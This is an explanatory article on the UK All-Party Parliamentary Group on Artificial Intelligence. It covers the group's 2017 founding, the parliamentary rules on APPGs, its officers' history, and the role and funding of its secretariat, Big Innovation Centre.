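# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence: its founding in 2017 and its structure

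## What kind of body is the group, and how was it founded?

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal cross-party group in the UK Parliament. It brings together MPs from the elected House of Commons and peers from the House of Lords to discuss AI and how public policy should respond to it. The group started in early 2017 with Stephen Metcalfe, then a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, as its first co-chairs. Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, runs the group's daily work as its secretariat. The group holds evidence meetings several times a year, at which invited speakers address parliamentarians and an outside audience on a set theme.

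### All-party groups and select committees

Parliament had 482 all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) in May 2025, according to *APPGs* (2025), a post by mySociety, a charity that tracks them. mySociety's *New on TheyWorkForYou* (2025) explains that APPGs have no formal powers but can have influence, which makes them "key sites for lobbying".

The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) set out the rules in force when the AI group began. It defines an APPG as a group that MPs and peers form around a subject that interests them. Any MP or peer may join, whatever their party. A group may also admit people from outside Parliament and charge them a fee, but they cannot vote.

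A group must register to use the title. The Commissioner keeps the Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups and publishes a new edition about every six weeks. A new group must submit its entry within 28 days of first electing officers. The entry gives the group's purpose, the date of that election, and each officer's name, party and post. It also names any outside organisation that provides a secretariat worth more than the registration threshold, and any outside source that gives the group more than £1,500 in a calendar year, whether in money or in services such as a secretariat's work. The Register does not list ordinary members; a group publishes their names on its website or supplies them on request.

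One of the Houses appoints a select committee, gives it a remit and receives its report. The House of Commons committee that drafted the current APPG rules, for example, is a select committee that can order any MP to appear before it and can demand documents from them, according to the Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). Neither House appoints an APPG, and an APPG has no power to make anyone appear or provide documents. Every APPG report must carry a notice on its cover that it is unofficial and that neither House has approved it.

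APPGs can resemble select committees in practice, and MPs have argued about how much that matters. In a Commons debate of 19 July 2023, which Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) reproduces from the official record, the Conservative MP Tim Loughton, who chaired at least nine groups, described some of them as "quasi-Select Committees". Sir Chris Bryant, chair of the Committee on Standards, objected that APPGs "do not have the authority of the whole House". Loughton agreed, but said that a group can use a select committee's methods to examine narrow subjects for which no committee has time. He cited the children's group, whose report on police searches of young children had, he said, led to a change in official guidance. APPGs have influence in this way, by persuading people who hold power.

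### The rules on officers, secretariats and money

Under the 2015 guide, a group needed at least four officers, all MPs or peers. At least two had to be MPs, at least one had to come from the governing party, and at least one from the main opposition. A peer could be co-chair, but the registered contact, the chair answerable for the group's compliance, had to be an MP. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards allowed outside secretariats on condition of disclosure. If a third party paid for the secretariat, the group had to explain this in its Register entry. A consultancy acting as secretariat had to reveal its commercial clients, and a charity its larger commercial donors, to anyone who asked. Groups that received more than £12,500 from outside in a year also had to publish an income and expenditure statement.

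By 2020 the Committee on Standards thought these safeguards were too weak for the number of groups, and it opened an inquiry. In 2022 it warned that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to politicians. It also called the groups a vital part of Parliament's work. It found little support in either House for banning outside secretariats, so it proposed two tiers of regulation instead.

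Every group must now have exactly four officers and at least 20 members, and no MP may be an officer of more than six groups. A foreign government may neither provide nor fund a secretariat. Heavier duties begin once a group's outside benefits pass £1,500 in a calendar year:

- An MP from outside the group, chosen by the Speaker, chairs its annual general meeting, and eight members of either House must attend instead of five.
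- The group publishes an annual report, with a statement on the checks its officers have made for foreign government funding.
- All four officers are jointly liable for compliance with these extra rules, where previously the chair alone answered for the group.

The AI group belongs in this heavier tier because its Register entry lists the secretariat's work as a benefit, and the Register includes only benefits above the threshold.

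Loughton's objections in the debate apply to it fairly directly. He said that four officers might represent only two parties, which hardly fits the name "all-party", and that counting benefits in kind would catch groups whose secretariat gives them no money, only its time and modest help such as paying for a room. The House still approved the rules, which took effect on 16 October 2023. Existing groups had until 31 March 2024 to hold a general meeting under them, so some accounts, including PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024), give the March date as the start. The Register shrank from 722 groups in March 2024 to 535 in May, by mySociety's count. Enforcement has been patchy. In the May 2025 edition, mySociety found several groups with only three officers and complained that Parliament was "not enforcing its own rules". The duty to check for foreign money has been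 tested at least once. In December 2025, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *4th Report* (2025), the Committee on Standards found an MP in breach over a secretariat that a foreign government had indirectly funded, and criticised the ambiguity of the APPG rules in the same report.

### The founding, date by date

Parliament was already examining AI when the group formed. The Commons Science and Technology Committee ran an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence from 22 March 2016 to 3 May 2017 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2016). Chris Green and Carol Monaghan, two MPs who attended the committee's session of 24 May 2016 (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016), later became officers of the AI group.

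Two sets of records cover the group's founding. One consists of the group's first report, *What is AI?* (2017), and an undated web page by its secretariat, Big Innovation Centre, titled *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. The other is the Register. Parallel Parliament, an independent website, copies the Register's data on its page *Artificial Intelligence APPG*.

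| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, no day given | "Extraordinary General Meeting" | Big Innovation Centre |
| January 2017 | Group established | APPG AI; Big Innovation Centre |
| 23 January 2017 | First declared period of secretariat support begins | Register data in Parallel Parliament |
| 20 March 2017 | First evidence meeting, House of Commons | APPG AI |
| 29 March 2017 | Group "first registered" | Parallel Parliament |

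The last date, 29 March, is almost certainly the publication date of a Register edition. Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026) lists that newer group as first registered on 13 April 2026, which is also the date of the later of the two Register editions compared in mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026). Similarly, in the AI group's own listing, one entry for the Bishop of Oxford ends on 2 May 2017, the date of the edition mentioned in the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2017). The public could therefore first see the group in the Register on 29 March. The group had already held two evidence meetings by then, but this does not indicate a breach, because the 28-day limit applies to submitting an entry, not publishing it.

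The group probably held its inaugural meeting on 23 January 2017. Every APPG must hold a new inaugural meeting and elect officers again after a general election, and the AI group's later periods of secretariat support began about a month after elections, on 10 July 2017 and 13 January 2020. If the first period began in the same way, the group elected its first officers on 23 January and had until 20 February to submit its register entry. The register came out about every six weeks, so the edition before 29 March would have appeared around the middle of February, and an entry sent close to the deadline could easily have been too late for it. This account is inferred from the pattern of dates, and 23 January might only be the day the secretariat's arrangement started.

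"Extraordinary general meeting" is the correct term for the 2016 meeting, even though the group did not yet exist. The 2015 guide uses it for any election of officers outside an annual general meeting, and gives a group's inaugural meeting as an example. The date is harder to explain. Had the group elected its first officers even on the last day of 2016, its entry would have been due by 28 January 2017, two months before it appeared. The founders may have held a preparatory meeting in 2016 and the formal election in January, the entry may have been late, or the web page may have the year wrong.

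There is no known independent record of the 2016 meeting. The All-Party Notices would be the place to look, because groups had to advertise such elections in that bulletin, normally a week ahead. The January 2017 date does have a source outside the secretariat, a King's College London news page titled *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*. It is weak support, because its sentence on the group's founding and aim matches the group's own publicity almost word for word.

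### The two founding co-chairs

Stephen Metcalfe was the MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, in Essex. The rules required a chair from the Commons, and he filled that role. The Register data list him as chair and registered contact, and he also chaired the first evidence meeting. His own website describes him as "a huge champion of science and technology in Parliament" in an account of a panel he chaired on making algorithms more transparent, and the description fits his role in the group.

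Clement-Jones gave the group a leader in the Lords and, soon, a link to a formal inquiry there. In July 2017 he published *Readiness for AI*, a short "provocation" for the group based on its debates, in which he asked how far people grasped the speed and scale of what was coming (Clement-Jones, 2017). As a Liberal Democrat, he belonged to neither the governing party nor the main opposition, so the two co-chairs alone could not satisfy the party rule. The group also needed a Labour officer, and Mark Hendrick MP, a vice-chair, met that requirement.

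### What the group says it is for

The group's formal purpose, as stated in the Register, is to address the "economic, social and ethical implications" of developing and implementing AI, according to data that Parallel Parliament last updated in May 2024. The group has described its aims more loosely elsewhere.

In March 2017 the group's stated purpose was mainly to learn. According to APPG AI, it existed to unpack the term AI, gather evidence and assess AI's impact, so that decision-makers would be equipped to make policy. Six months later an overview, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), gave the purpose as addressing "ethical issues and new industry norms", and asked how new business models and data should be regulated. The programme for 2023–24 still included ethics, repeating the Register's three adjectives (APPG AI, 2023). By October 2024 the opening statement no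 longer mentioned ethics, and APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named only social and economic implications. The May 2025 brochure, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), added "governance", and all three remain in the brochure for 2026–27, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

The missing word matters less than it might seem, because the 2026–27 programme has a whole theme on law, ethics and safety, and the brochure is publicity that the group can reword without changing its Register entry. The same brochure's added aim to "unleash the full potential of AI in all sectors" while ensuring responsible use is more telling, because the Register's wording is neutral about whether Britain should want more AI. The group's optimism dates back to its first meeting, whose summary ended with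 the view that the opportunities far outweighed the risks, provided that problems of employment, inequality and privacy received attention. But the 2026–27 brochure also promises Parliament "impartial, evidence-based insights", and the group will find it harder to show that it is impartial about AI after declaring its hopes for the technology.

### "The only permanent, authoritative voice"

Where AI is concerned, the same brochure calls the group the "only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament". An earlier membership leaflet (APPG AI, 2021) called it the permanent authoritative voice, without the word "only".

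The word "permanent" misdescribes the group's formal status. Loughton reminded the House in the 2023 debate that no APPG exists in a new Parliament until members form it again. The AI group has been re-formed after each election since it was founded, in 2017, 2019 and 2024, and has therefore continued for nearly ten years. Big Innovation Centre also calls APPGs in general "permanent voices" on their subjects, so even in this looser sense the word does not distinguish the AI group from the others.

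Whether the group is the "only" one of its kind depends on what one counts. A group on data analytics was in the Register from June 2016, before the AI group, and the newer group on data and emerging technologies covers related subjects. The Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned witnesses on AI earlier than any of these groups. The AI group may be Parliament's longest-running group devoted to AI, which is a smaller claim than being the only one.

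"Authoritative" is the hardest of the three to defend. Authority "within the UK Parliament" comes from the Houses, and neither has given the group any, though a group may earn authority of another kind through the quality of its evidence. Under the rules, groups should also avoid presenting themselves in ways that invite confusion with select committees. Describing the group as an authoritative parliamentary voice that holds "evidence meetings" comes close to breaking this rule, although the brochure opens with a description of APPGs as informal.

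On 29 June 2017, in the group's first year, the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which did have such authority. Its task was to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in the field, the same three adjectives as in the group's Register entry. Its members included three peers from the group: Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee; Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who was the group's first treasurer; and Lord Holmes of Richmond. The committee had to report to the House by 31 March 2018, according to the notice of its appointment, UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017).

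The committee was temporary. UK Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso* shows that he served on it for less than nine months, until 13 March 2018. The group has lasted years longer, but while both existed, only the committee spoke to the House with authority. In its findings for 2017, APPG AI (2017) listed a submission to the Lords committee among the year's outputs. The group submitted evidence as outside organisations do, even though its own co-chair chaired the committee.

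## Who have its officers and members been?

The members of an all-party group elect its officers, and the AI group began with nine. The group's report on its first meeting, in March 2017, lists them and their posts. The party affiliations in the table come from Parallel Parliament, whose copy of the Register also gives each officer's dates in post up to May 2024.

| Officer | Post | Party or group | House |
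|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Metcalfe | Co-chair | Conservative | Commons |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Co-chair | Liberal Democrat | Lords |
| Chris Green | Secretary | Conservative | Commons |
| Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford | Treasurer | Bishops | Lords |
| Baroness Kramer | Vice-chair | Liberal Democrat | Lords |
| Lord Janvrin | Vice-chair | Crossbench | Lords |
| Lord Broers | Vice-chair | Crossbench | Lords |
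| Mark Hendrick | Vice-chair | Labour (Co-op) | Commons |
| Carol Monaghan | Vice-chair | Scottish National Party (SNP) | Commons |

Five of the officers were peers and four were MPs. Three belonged to no party. Janvrin and Broers were crossbenchers, the independent members of the Lords, and the third was a bishop, who sat there by virtue of office. The Conservatives, then in government, had two officers, both MPs, the Liberal Democrats had two, both peers, and Labour had one, Hendrick.

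Hendrick, the group's one Labour officer at the time, almost certainly never left, although Parallel Parliament lists him as departing on 20 December 2017 and joining again on 31 January 2018. A departure date in these data seems to be the date of the last Register edition that included the officer. Viscount Camrose, a later vice-chair, is listed as joining and departing on the same day, 22 February 2023, which makes sense if he appeared in a single edition. Hendrick's two dates are exactly six weeks apart, the Register's normal interval between editions, so he was probably in both editions and only the form of his entry changed.

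### Growth to seventeen officers

Four vice-chairs first appear in the Register data on 21 November 2018, bringing the total to thirteen. They were the Labour MP Justin Madders, the Conservative peers Lord Holmes of Richmond and Lord Willetts, and Baroness McGregor-Smith, whom Parallel Parliament lists as non-affiliated.

The group had by then listed Holmes and Willetts as officers for almost a year. Its findings for 2017, dated 6 December that year, include both. The Register's publication cycle can delay a name by a few weeks, but not by eleven months. Either nobody told the Commissioner promptly, or the group gave the two peers the title before formally electing them. Either way, a name on the group's lists is weaker evidence of office than a name in the Register. This matters most after 2024, when the group's lists become the main source on its officers.

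Darren Jones, a Labour MP, joined in February 2020. Four more vice-chairs appear from March 2022:

- Baroness Rock, a Conservative peer
- Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer
- the Earl of Erroll, a crossbench peer
- Patrick Grady, an SNP MP

Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, and Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, followed in February 2023. Broers and Jones had left by then, but the total still reached eighteen. Camrose became the government's minister for AI in March 2023, which probably explains why he was listed in only one edition.

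That left seventeen officers at the end of 2023, including eight of the original nine. Eleven were peers, and thirteen were vice-chairs. The title of vice-chair was probably more a mark of support than a job, since a group that meets several times a year has little need for thirteen deputies. The old rules set no maximum number of officers, which also let the group cover a wide political range: five Conservatives, four Labour members, two Liberal Democrats, two SNP MPs, two crossbenchers, a bishop and a non-affiliated peer.

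### The cut to four

Fifteen of the seventeen have the same departure date, 13 December 2023. If that is the date of the last edition that listed them, they left in the six weeks before the next edition, of 24 January 2024, which lists a new and much smaller team. Metcalfe stayed as chair, and Labour MP Dawn Butler and Conservative MP Dean Russell joined as vice-chairs.

Parallel Parliament counts four officers in its heading for this team but names only those three. The fourth was very probably Clement-Jones, whom it does not list among the former officers either. Metcalfe's title also suggests that there was a second chair. APPG AI (2018) called him "Co-Chair", and so did APPG AI (2024), in a document on a meeting of 26 February 2024 about the government's AI white paper. The Register data list him as "Chair & Registered Contact", but the Register uses that title even where a group has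 two chairs. In November 2024, for example, the group on access to justice had one MP as "Chair & Registered Contact" and a peer as "Co-Chair", according to mySociety.

The new limit of four officers best explains the size of the cut. The AI group went from seventeen officers to four shortly before the deadline for complying, and fifteen people left together. Many groups did not adapt at all. mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) counted 444 groups in the edition of 8 April 2024, after 278 had dropped out since that of 6 March. The AI group had reorganised two months before that drop.

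However, the limit does not explain the group's choice of officers. Butler and Russell were both new, and the group chose them over experienced officers from their own parties, including Hendrick and Green. Parallel Parliament lists Hendrick with only four other groups, on Germany, Japan, Norway and Thailand. If that was also true at the time, he could have stayed without exceeding the cap of six groups per MP. The rules required only two of the four officers to be MPs, so the group could have kept two peers, but it gave one of those places to a third MP. There is no public account of how it chose.

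This greatly narrowed the group's political range. The SNP, the crossbenchers and the bishops lost their places, and the number of officers from the Lords fell from eleven to one.

### A new co-chair after the 2024 election

That team lasted only a few months. The group lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and Metcalfe and Russell both left the Commons at the July election. Of the six MPs in the older, larger team of officers in December 2023, only Hendrick and Madders sat in the new Parliament. Clement-Jones, who as a peer does not face elections, is the only one of the original nine officers still in post.

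The group held its first general meeting of the new Parliament on 21 October 2024, according to Register data in mySociety. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who had entered the Commons that summer, replaced Metcalfe as co-chair. APPG AI's *AI and Government* (2025) identifies her and Clement-Jones as co-chairs in a photograph from a meeting on 20 January 2025. As in 2017, the co-chairs were an MP from the governing party and a Liberal Democrat peer, although the governing party had changed.

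Gardner joined the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 21 October 2024, the day of the group's meeting, and remained a member until 11 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner*. Her parliamentary address was also the registered contact for the all-party group on digital identity that autumn, according to the changes mySociety recorded. Like Clement-Jones in 2017, she sat on a select committee while being one of the group's leaders.

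### Is the group still registered?

Parallel Parliament's page on the group lists Metcalfe as chair, but the site has not replaced the entry since 30 May 2024, the day Parliament was dissolved. The old date does not mean that the group never registered again.

mySociety's change logs settle the matter. The charity compares each official edition of the Register with the one before and lists every difference. Between the editions of 9 October and 20 November 2024 it counted 138 new groups, as Parliament's all-party groups re-formed after the election. The AI group was probably one of them, because it met on 21 October and registered its secretariat's support on 6 November.

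mySociety lists changes to the AI group's entry between the register editions of 12 January and 23 February 2026, so the group was in both. One change was the date of its latest annual general meeting, which moved from 21 October 2024 to 26 January 2026. The new meeting came before the group's reporting deadline of 21 February, and many other groups had a similar gap of about fifteen months, meeting in October 2024 and next in January or February 2026. mySociety's next comparison shows the group in the edition of 13 April 2026, with a new period of secretariat support registered on 30 March.

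Neither comparison lists any change of officers, but a log of changes does not name the people who stay, so the names here come from the group's brochures. APPG AI (2025), published in November 2025, lists Gardner and Clement-Jones as co-chairs and Butler and Lord Ranger as vice-chairs. APPG AI (2026), published in June 2026, lists the same four. The January meeting fell between the two brochures, so the group's lists and the Register data agree that the meeting left the officers unchanged. Butler and Clement-Jones are the only officers to have served both before and after the election. Ranger, who entered the Lords as a Conservative in 2023, is the second officer from that House, alongside Clement-Jones.

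| Date | Officers | MPs | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| December 2023 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| January 2024 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The count for January 2024 includes Clement-Jones. The count for 2026 excludes another title, "honorary vice-chair", which the group has used since the election. APPG AI (2024), the first brochure of the new Parliament, dated 23 October 2024, gives the title to Lord Taylor of Warwick, and the June 2026 brochure still uses it. An honorary vice-chair cannot be a fifth officer. The title lets the group associate more parliamentarians with its leadership, much as its long list of vice-chairs once did, but it should not carry the officers' joint liability for compliance. Counting every vice-chair in a brochure therefore gives a higher number than the Register allows.

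### What ordinary membership involves

MPs and peers who join the group have few obligations. They can vote for its officers at general meetings and attend its evidence meetings, and each counts towards the minimum of 20 members that every all-party group now needs. The AI group's continued registration implies that it has declared at least that many. Its annual general meeting needs only eight parliamentarians, so a member may stay on the list for years without doing much.

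Some members are more active than others. The January 2025 photograph includes two people titled "Parliamentary Member". One was the Bishop of Oxford, who had been an officer for almost seven years and kept attending after the cut. The other was Baroness Uddin, a non-affiliated peer who was later an officer of the all-party group on cyber security and business resilience. The group's political range is therefore wider than that of its four officers, since people from outside the main parties can still take part even though they no longer have a route to office.

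The groups themselves, not the Register, provide the names of ordinary members. In October 2024 the Labour MP Phil Brickell asked whether the House of Commons Commission, which oversees the running of the House, would make every APPG publish a full list. StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024) reproduces the reply, which was that the rules already require this and that the list must include outside members as well as parliamentarians.

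In practice, membership lists are scattered. mySociety can process the Register automatically, but in May 2025 it had to ask for volunteers to help collect the lists. The AI group prints its members' names in brochures, and Big Innovation Centre describes its membership lists as public. These are the group's own statements, with no official list to check them against, and being listed as a member doesn't show how often someone attended.

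The lists also need careful reading because outsiders can join the group as "Associates". Big Innovation Centre offers them early invitations to events and a directory entry. Neither Associates nor the business and university figures on the group's Advisory Board are parliamentary members.

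## What does Big Innovation Centre do as secretariat, and who pays for it?

Big Innovation Centre dates its work to 2011, according to a 2018 brochure for APPG AI and its sister group on blockchain. The back page of APPG AI's March 2017 report lists it as a company limited by shares. Such a company has shareholders and can pay them profits, whereas British charities and non-profit bodies more often use a form without shareholders. The secretariat is therefore a business, though its legal form does not show whether it has ever paid a dividend.

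Professor Birgitte Andersen was Big Innovation Centre's chief executive when the group began and still was in June 2026. The group's 2023–24 programme, published in September 2023, lists two people in the secretariat, Andersen and a project coordinator.

The company has also served other all-party groups. It ran the blockchain group in 2018, and its undated web page *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* lists a third group, on digital finance. It has since lost or given up at least part of this work. According to data compiled by mySociety, from March 2025 the Register names the British Blockchain Association as the source of the blockchain group's secretariat. The company's current page on its secretariat role mentions only the AI group.

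Some politicians have worked with the company on more than one project. The 2018 brochure advertises an "AI Global Governance Commission" led by a member of Big Innovation Centre's staff. It names the Labour MP Darren Jones as founder and chair of the commission's network of politicians. Jones was then an officer of the blockchain group and an ordinary member of the AI group. He became an officer of the AI group in 2020. The brochure also invites companies to sponsor the commission.

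The group chooses its own secretariat, so its brochures of October 2024 and June 2026 are wrong to describe Big Innovation Centre as "appointed by the UK Parliament".

### What the secretariat does

The secretariat's duties have hardly changed in recent years. APPG AI's 2023–24 programme and its latest brochure both make the secretariat responsible for delivering the group's programme, organising its outputs, managing relations with stakeholders and partners, and "advocacy and outreach".

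Most of this is event work. The 2023–24 programme was to include six evidence meetings and four Advisory Board meetings a year, with a dinner and a Christmas reception in Parliament. After each evidence meeting, the secretariat was to publish a written brief for both Houses, including the speakers' written evidence, and a video recording about two weeks later. It also runs Pavilion, the company's own online platform, where people book places at the group's events and find its publications. Pavilion's web address includes the company's initials, and anyone who wants to follow the group closely does so through the company.

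Advocacy stands out on the list because it goes beyond administrative work such as booking rooms and writing up meetings. Big Innovation Centre says its work for APPGs includes advocating policies that "unlock a vibrant as well as a competitive digital economy". Few MPs would object to that aim, but it is a policy position, and the company holds it while writing the reports of a group that promises Parliament impartial evidence.

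### How the money runs

Organisations that want to support the group pay Big Innovation Centre, which spends the money on running it. Parliament does not fund the group. The group declares the company's work in the Register as a benefit in kind from Big Innovation Centre and names the paying organisations in the description. The group apparently receives no money itself. Parallel Parliament, which copies the Register's data, records no direct financial benefits for it up to May 2024, and the group's 2024–25 entry lists only a benefit in kind.

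The official Register gives the value of such work in bands of £1,500. For the year from 21 October 2024, the band was £90,001 to £91,500, according to mySociety. Parallel Parliament's copy of the earlier entries leaves out the values, so it does not show whether they have risen or fallen.

The figure is high for an APPG but not exceptional. In the same data, many groups declared secretariats worth less than £3,000, while the carbon monoxide group's was worth at least £127,501 and the anti-corruption group's at least £147,001.

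Nineteen organisations shared the AI group's bill. Equal shares would have been about £4,800 each, but the Register does not give the actual shares, so readers cannot tell whether Deloitte paid the same as a start-up or ten times as much. The value of the company's work also may not match what it received. Register entries are more informative when money goes to a group directly. The beer group's entry, for example, lists the amount and date of each brewer's payment, such as £4,950 from Heineken in December 2025, according to mySociety.

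The 2023–24 programme says the group is "not supported by the national budget, or tax payment". That was not quite true, because the same document lists Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, among the supporters. The Register also names Innovate UK as one of the payers for 2024–25.

### Who has paid

The table lists the payers named in successive Register entries. The data up to January 2024 come from Parallel Parliament, and the last row comes from mySociety.

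| Period begins | Payers named | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 7 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC | – |
| July 2017, 2018 and 2019 | None | – | – |
| January 2020 | 13 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution (BSI), Creative England, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, Rialto | Barclays, BP, KPMG, Oxford University |
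| January 2021 and 2022 | 7 | Capita | Blue Prism, Creative England, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Rialto |
| January 2023 and 2024 | 7 | Brunel University London, Ernst & Young (EY) | Capita, Dufrain |
| October 2024 | 19 | AMI, BT, Capgemini, Centre for the Governance of AI, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Queen Mary University of London, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX | PwC |

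Deloitte appears in every entry that names payers. The law firm Olswang does too, if we count CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, which it formed by merging with two other firms in 2017. PwC appears until the January 2024 entry, and BSI and the law firm Osborne Clarke have appeared since 2020.

Consultancies and law firms have been the steadiest payers. They sell advice on adopting AI and complying with the rules on it, so they have an interest in AI policy, though a less direct one than the companies that build the most advanced models. Microsoft paid in 2020, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in any entry up to October 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI is an unusual payer because it is a research organisation that studies AI's risks and how to govern them.

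### Gaps in the entries

The group's own publications do not always match the Register. The report on its first meeting, in March 2017, thanks the seven supporters listed in the Register and an eighth, EDF Energy. The Register's first period began in January, so EDF may have joined after the group wrote its entry.

The entries that begin in July 2017, 2018 and 2019 list no payers and describe the benefit only as "Secretariat", or as services such as research and printing. The first entry's declared period ran until 22 January 2018, and the next entry that lists payers begins on 13 January 2020, which leaves a larger gap of almost two years. Since the rules already required groups to disclose such payers, either Big Innovation Centre paid the cost itself in those years or the entries were incomplete.

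The January 2024 entry is harder to defend. It names the same seven payers as the year before, although the group's own list of supporters had changed a good deal since then. The July 2023 edition of APPG AI's programme lists nine supporters, and the September edition lists thirteen. Only six of those thirteen appear in the January Register entry. The missing seven are AMI, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK and Rialto. PwC is in the Register entry but on neither of the group's lists.

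Most likely, somebody renewed the old entry without updating the names. The seven might have supported the group in some way that did not count as paying for its secretariat, but six of them appear as payers in the next entry, in October 2024. If they were already paying in January, their names were missing from the Register for nine months, although they were in the group's programme.

The October 2024 entry is much better, because it names all 19 payers and the group registered it 16 days after the period began. That period ended on 20 October 2025, but the group did not register a new one until 30 March 2026, more than five months later. mySociety lists no change to the group's entry between the September and December editions, or in the next edition, of 12 January 2026. Big Innovation Centre kept working in between, since a November 2025 brochure from APPG AI names it as secretariat under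 the style "BIC London". Delays are common among APPGs, but this one was long. The children's group, whose secretariat's previous period had the same dates, registered its renewal on 2 December 2025.

The Advisory Board is a rough guide to who supports the group now. APPG AI's October 2024 brochure listed 20 organisations with seats: the 19 payers in the Register and Onfido, an identity verification company. By June 2026, 13 of the 19 still had seats. The newcomers included Meta, the software company IFS, the universities of Sheffield and Surrey, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Onfido had a seat without being listed as a payer, so the newcomers are probably supporters, but their seats don't confirm it. If Meta pays, the group has a supporter that develops large AI models.

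### What supporters and members get

A supporter's main benefit is its seat on the Advisory Board. Under the 2023–24 programme, the board is reserved for representatives of "Partner organisations" and meets four times a year to help set the group's topics. According to the sponsorship section, the money pays for research, publications, events, video, finding speakers, the website, communications and "policy impact". The section gives no price, and interested organisations are asked to email the secretariat. Companies can also partner on a reception for around 200 guests, usually held on Parliament's terrace.

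Individuals have been able to join for much less. One membership leaflet from APPG AI gives the price of standard membership as £250 a year, or £500 for two years, which is no saving. A free account gave access to publications, videos and online meetings. Paying members also got:

- priority booking for evidence meetings in person, showcases and the annual reception
- a listing as an "official Member"
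- the right to publish in the online library, post in the forum and, under special rules, host fringe events

A 2021 leaflet from APPG AI offers much the same without stating a price. It also offers members a chance to influence the future "with Blockchain and other emerging technologies", so the company evidently reused text from its other group. Both leaflets give the company's address for enquiries, and the Register shows no money reaching the group, so the fees presumably went to Big Innovation Centre.

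The title "Official Member" overstates the role, since its holders cannot vote. Big Innovation Centre now offers outsiders the status of Associate instead. The company notes that the group's reports and events calendar are public, so an Associate mainly gains an early invitation to events and therefore a better chance of attending.

Big Innovation Centre is franker in its sales material than the group is in its statements about itself. It tells potential partners that they will have a "unique opportunity to impact" the regulatory landscape, and says it uses its network to give clients "access to the relevant people".

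### The argument over paid secretariats

Arrangements like this prompted the Committee on Standards' warning about bought access, and mySociety calls APPGs key sites "for money to enter Parliament". An MP who chairs a group has little time to plan its meetings, so whoever runs the secretariat has a large say in which subjects come up and who speaks. If companies with an interest in the group's subject pay for the secretariat, they may gain influence without asking an MP for anything.

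Those warnings are about APPGs in general, and some groups fit them better than others. For example, two bus manufacturers, Alexander Dennis and Wrightbus, pay for the secretariat of the group on British buses. The AI group's 19 funders include competitors, universities and a standards body, which are unlikely to want the same policy. The parliamentary authorities have made no known finding against the AI group or Big Innovation Centre. The weaknesses in the group's Register entries are a specific criticism of record-keeping, but they do not show that anyone bought influence.

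Anyone can look up who pays, which is one defence of the arrangement, and the 2024–25 list was full and prompt. Gaps in disclosure before and after that list weaken this defence, as does the lack of individual amounts.

They can also point out that MPs and peers remain in charge. The elected officers chair the meetings, and they have a reason to watch the secretariat because they are jointly liable for compliance. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on how closely busy politicians supervise the people who draw up the programme.

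The company replies that it and its APPGs have "always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", but does not name the guidelines. It adds that the registry of consultant lobbyists has never listed it as a lobbying entity. This is weak evidence, because the 2014 law behind the registry covers only firms that contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. A company that only arranged meetings with backbench MPs and peers would not need to register.

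The programmes give mixed evidence about whose interests the group serves. When it planned a March 2024 session on AI in the legal sector, the group had two law firms among its supporters. It proposed to ask whether customers would be "more likely to use a particular law firm" if it used AI, which is a marketing question for law firms rather than a matter for Parliament. But the 2026–27 programme includes a session on Britain's dependence on American technology companies, which Meta is unlikely to have requested. It also introduces a session on young people's views with the complaint that "billionaires and entrepreneurs drive the AI agenda".

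## How do outside organisations and experts take part?

Outsiders can take part in the group's work by sitting on its Advisory Board, giving evidence at a meeting or attending one. There have occasionally been other routes. CMS (2019), a law firm that supported the group from its first year, announced that its lawyer Rachel Free had joined the group's Data Governance Taskforce. According to a brochure from APPG AI, the group planned a breakfast briefing for June 2026 with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four UK regulators. The forum's chief executive was to chair it, although the group promises in the same brochure that parliamentarians chair every event.

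### The Advisory Board

According to Big Innovation Centre, the board gives feedback, helps the group's officers shape strategy and offers direction for the group's work. It has no vote. Each of its four meetings in 2026 fell on the same day as an evidence meeting. The group also paired the meetings this way in 2017, when it scheduled 50 minutes for each board meeting, ending ten minutes before the evidence meeting. Four meetings of that length allow three hours and twenty minutes of formal advice a year, though board members could also stay on and talk to the MPs and peers at the evidence meeting.

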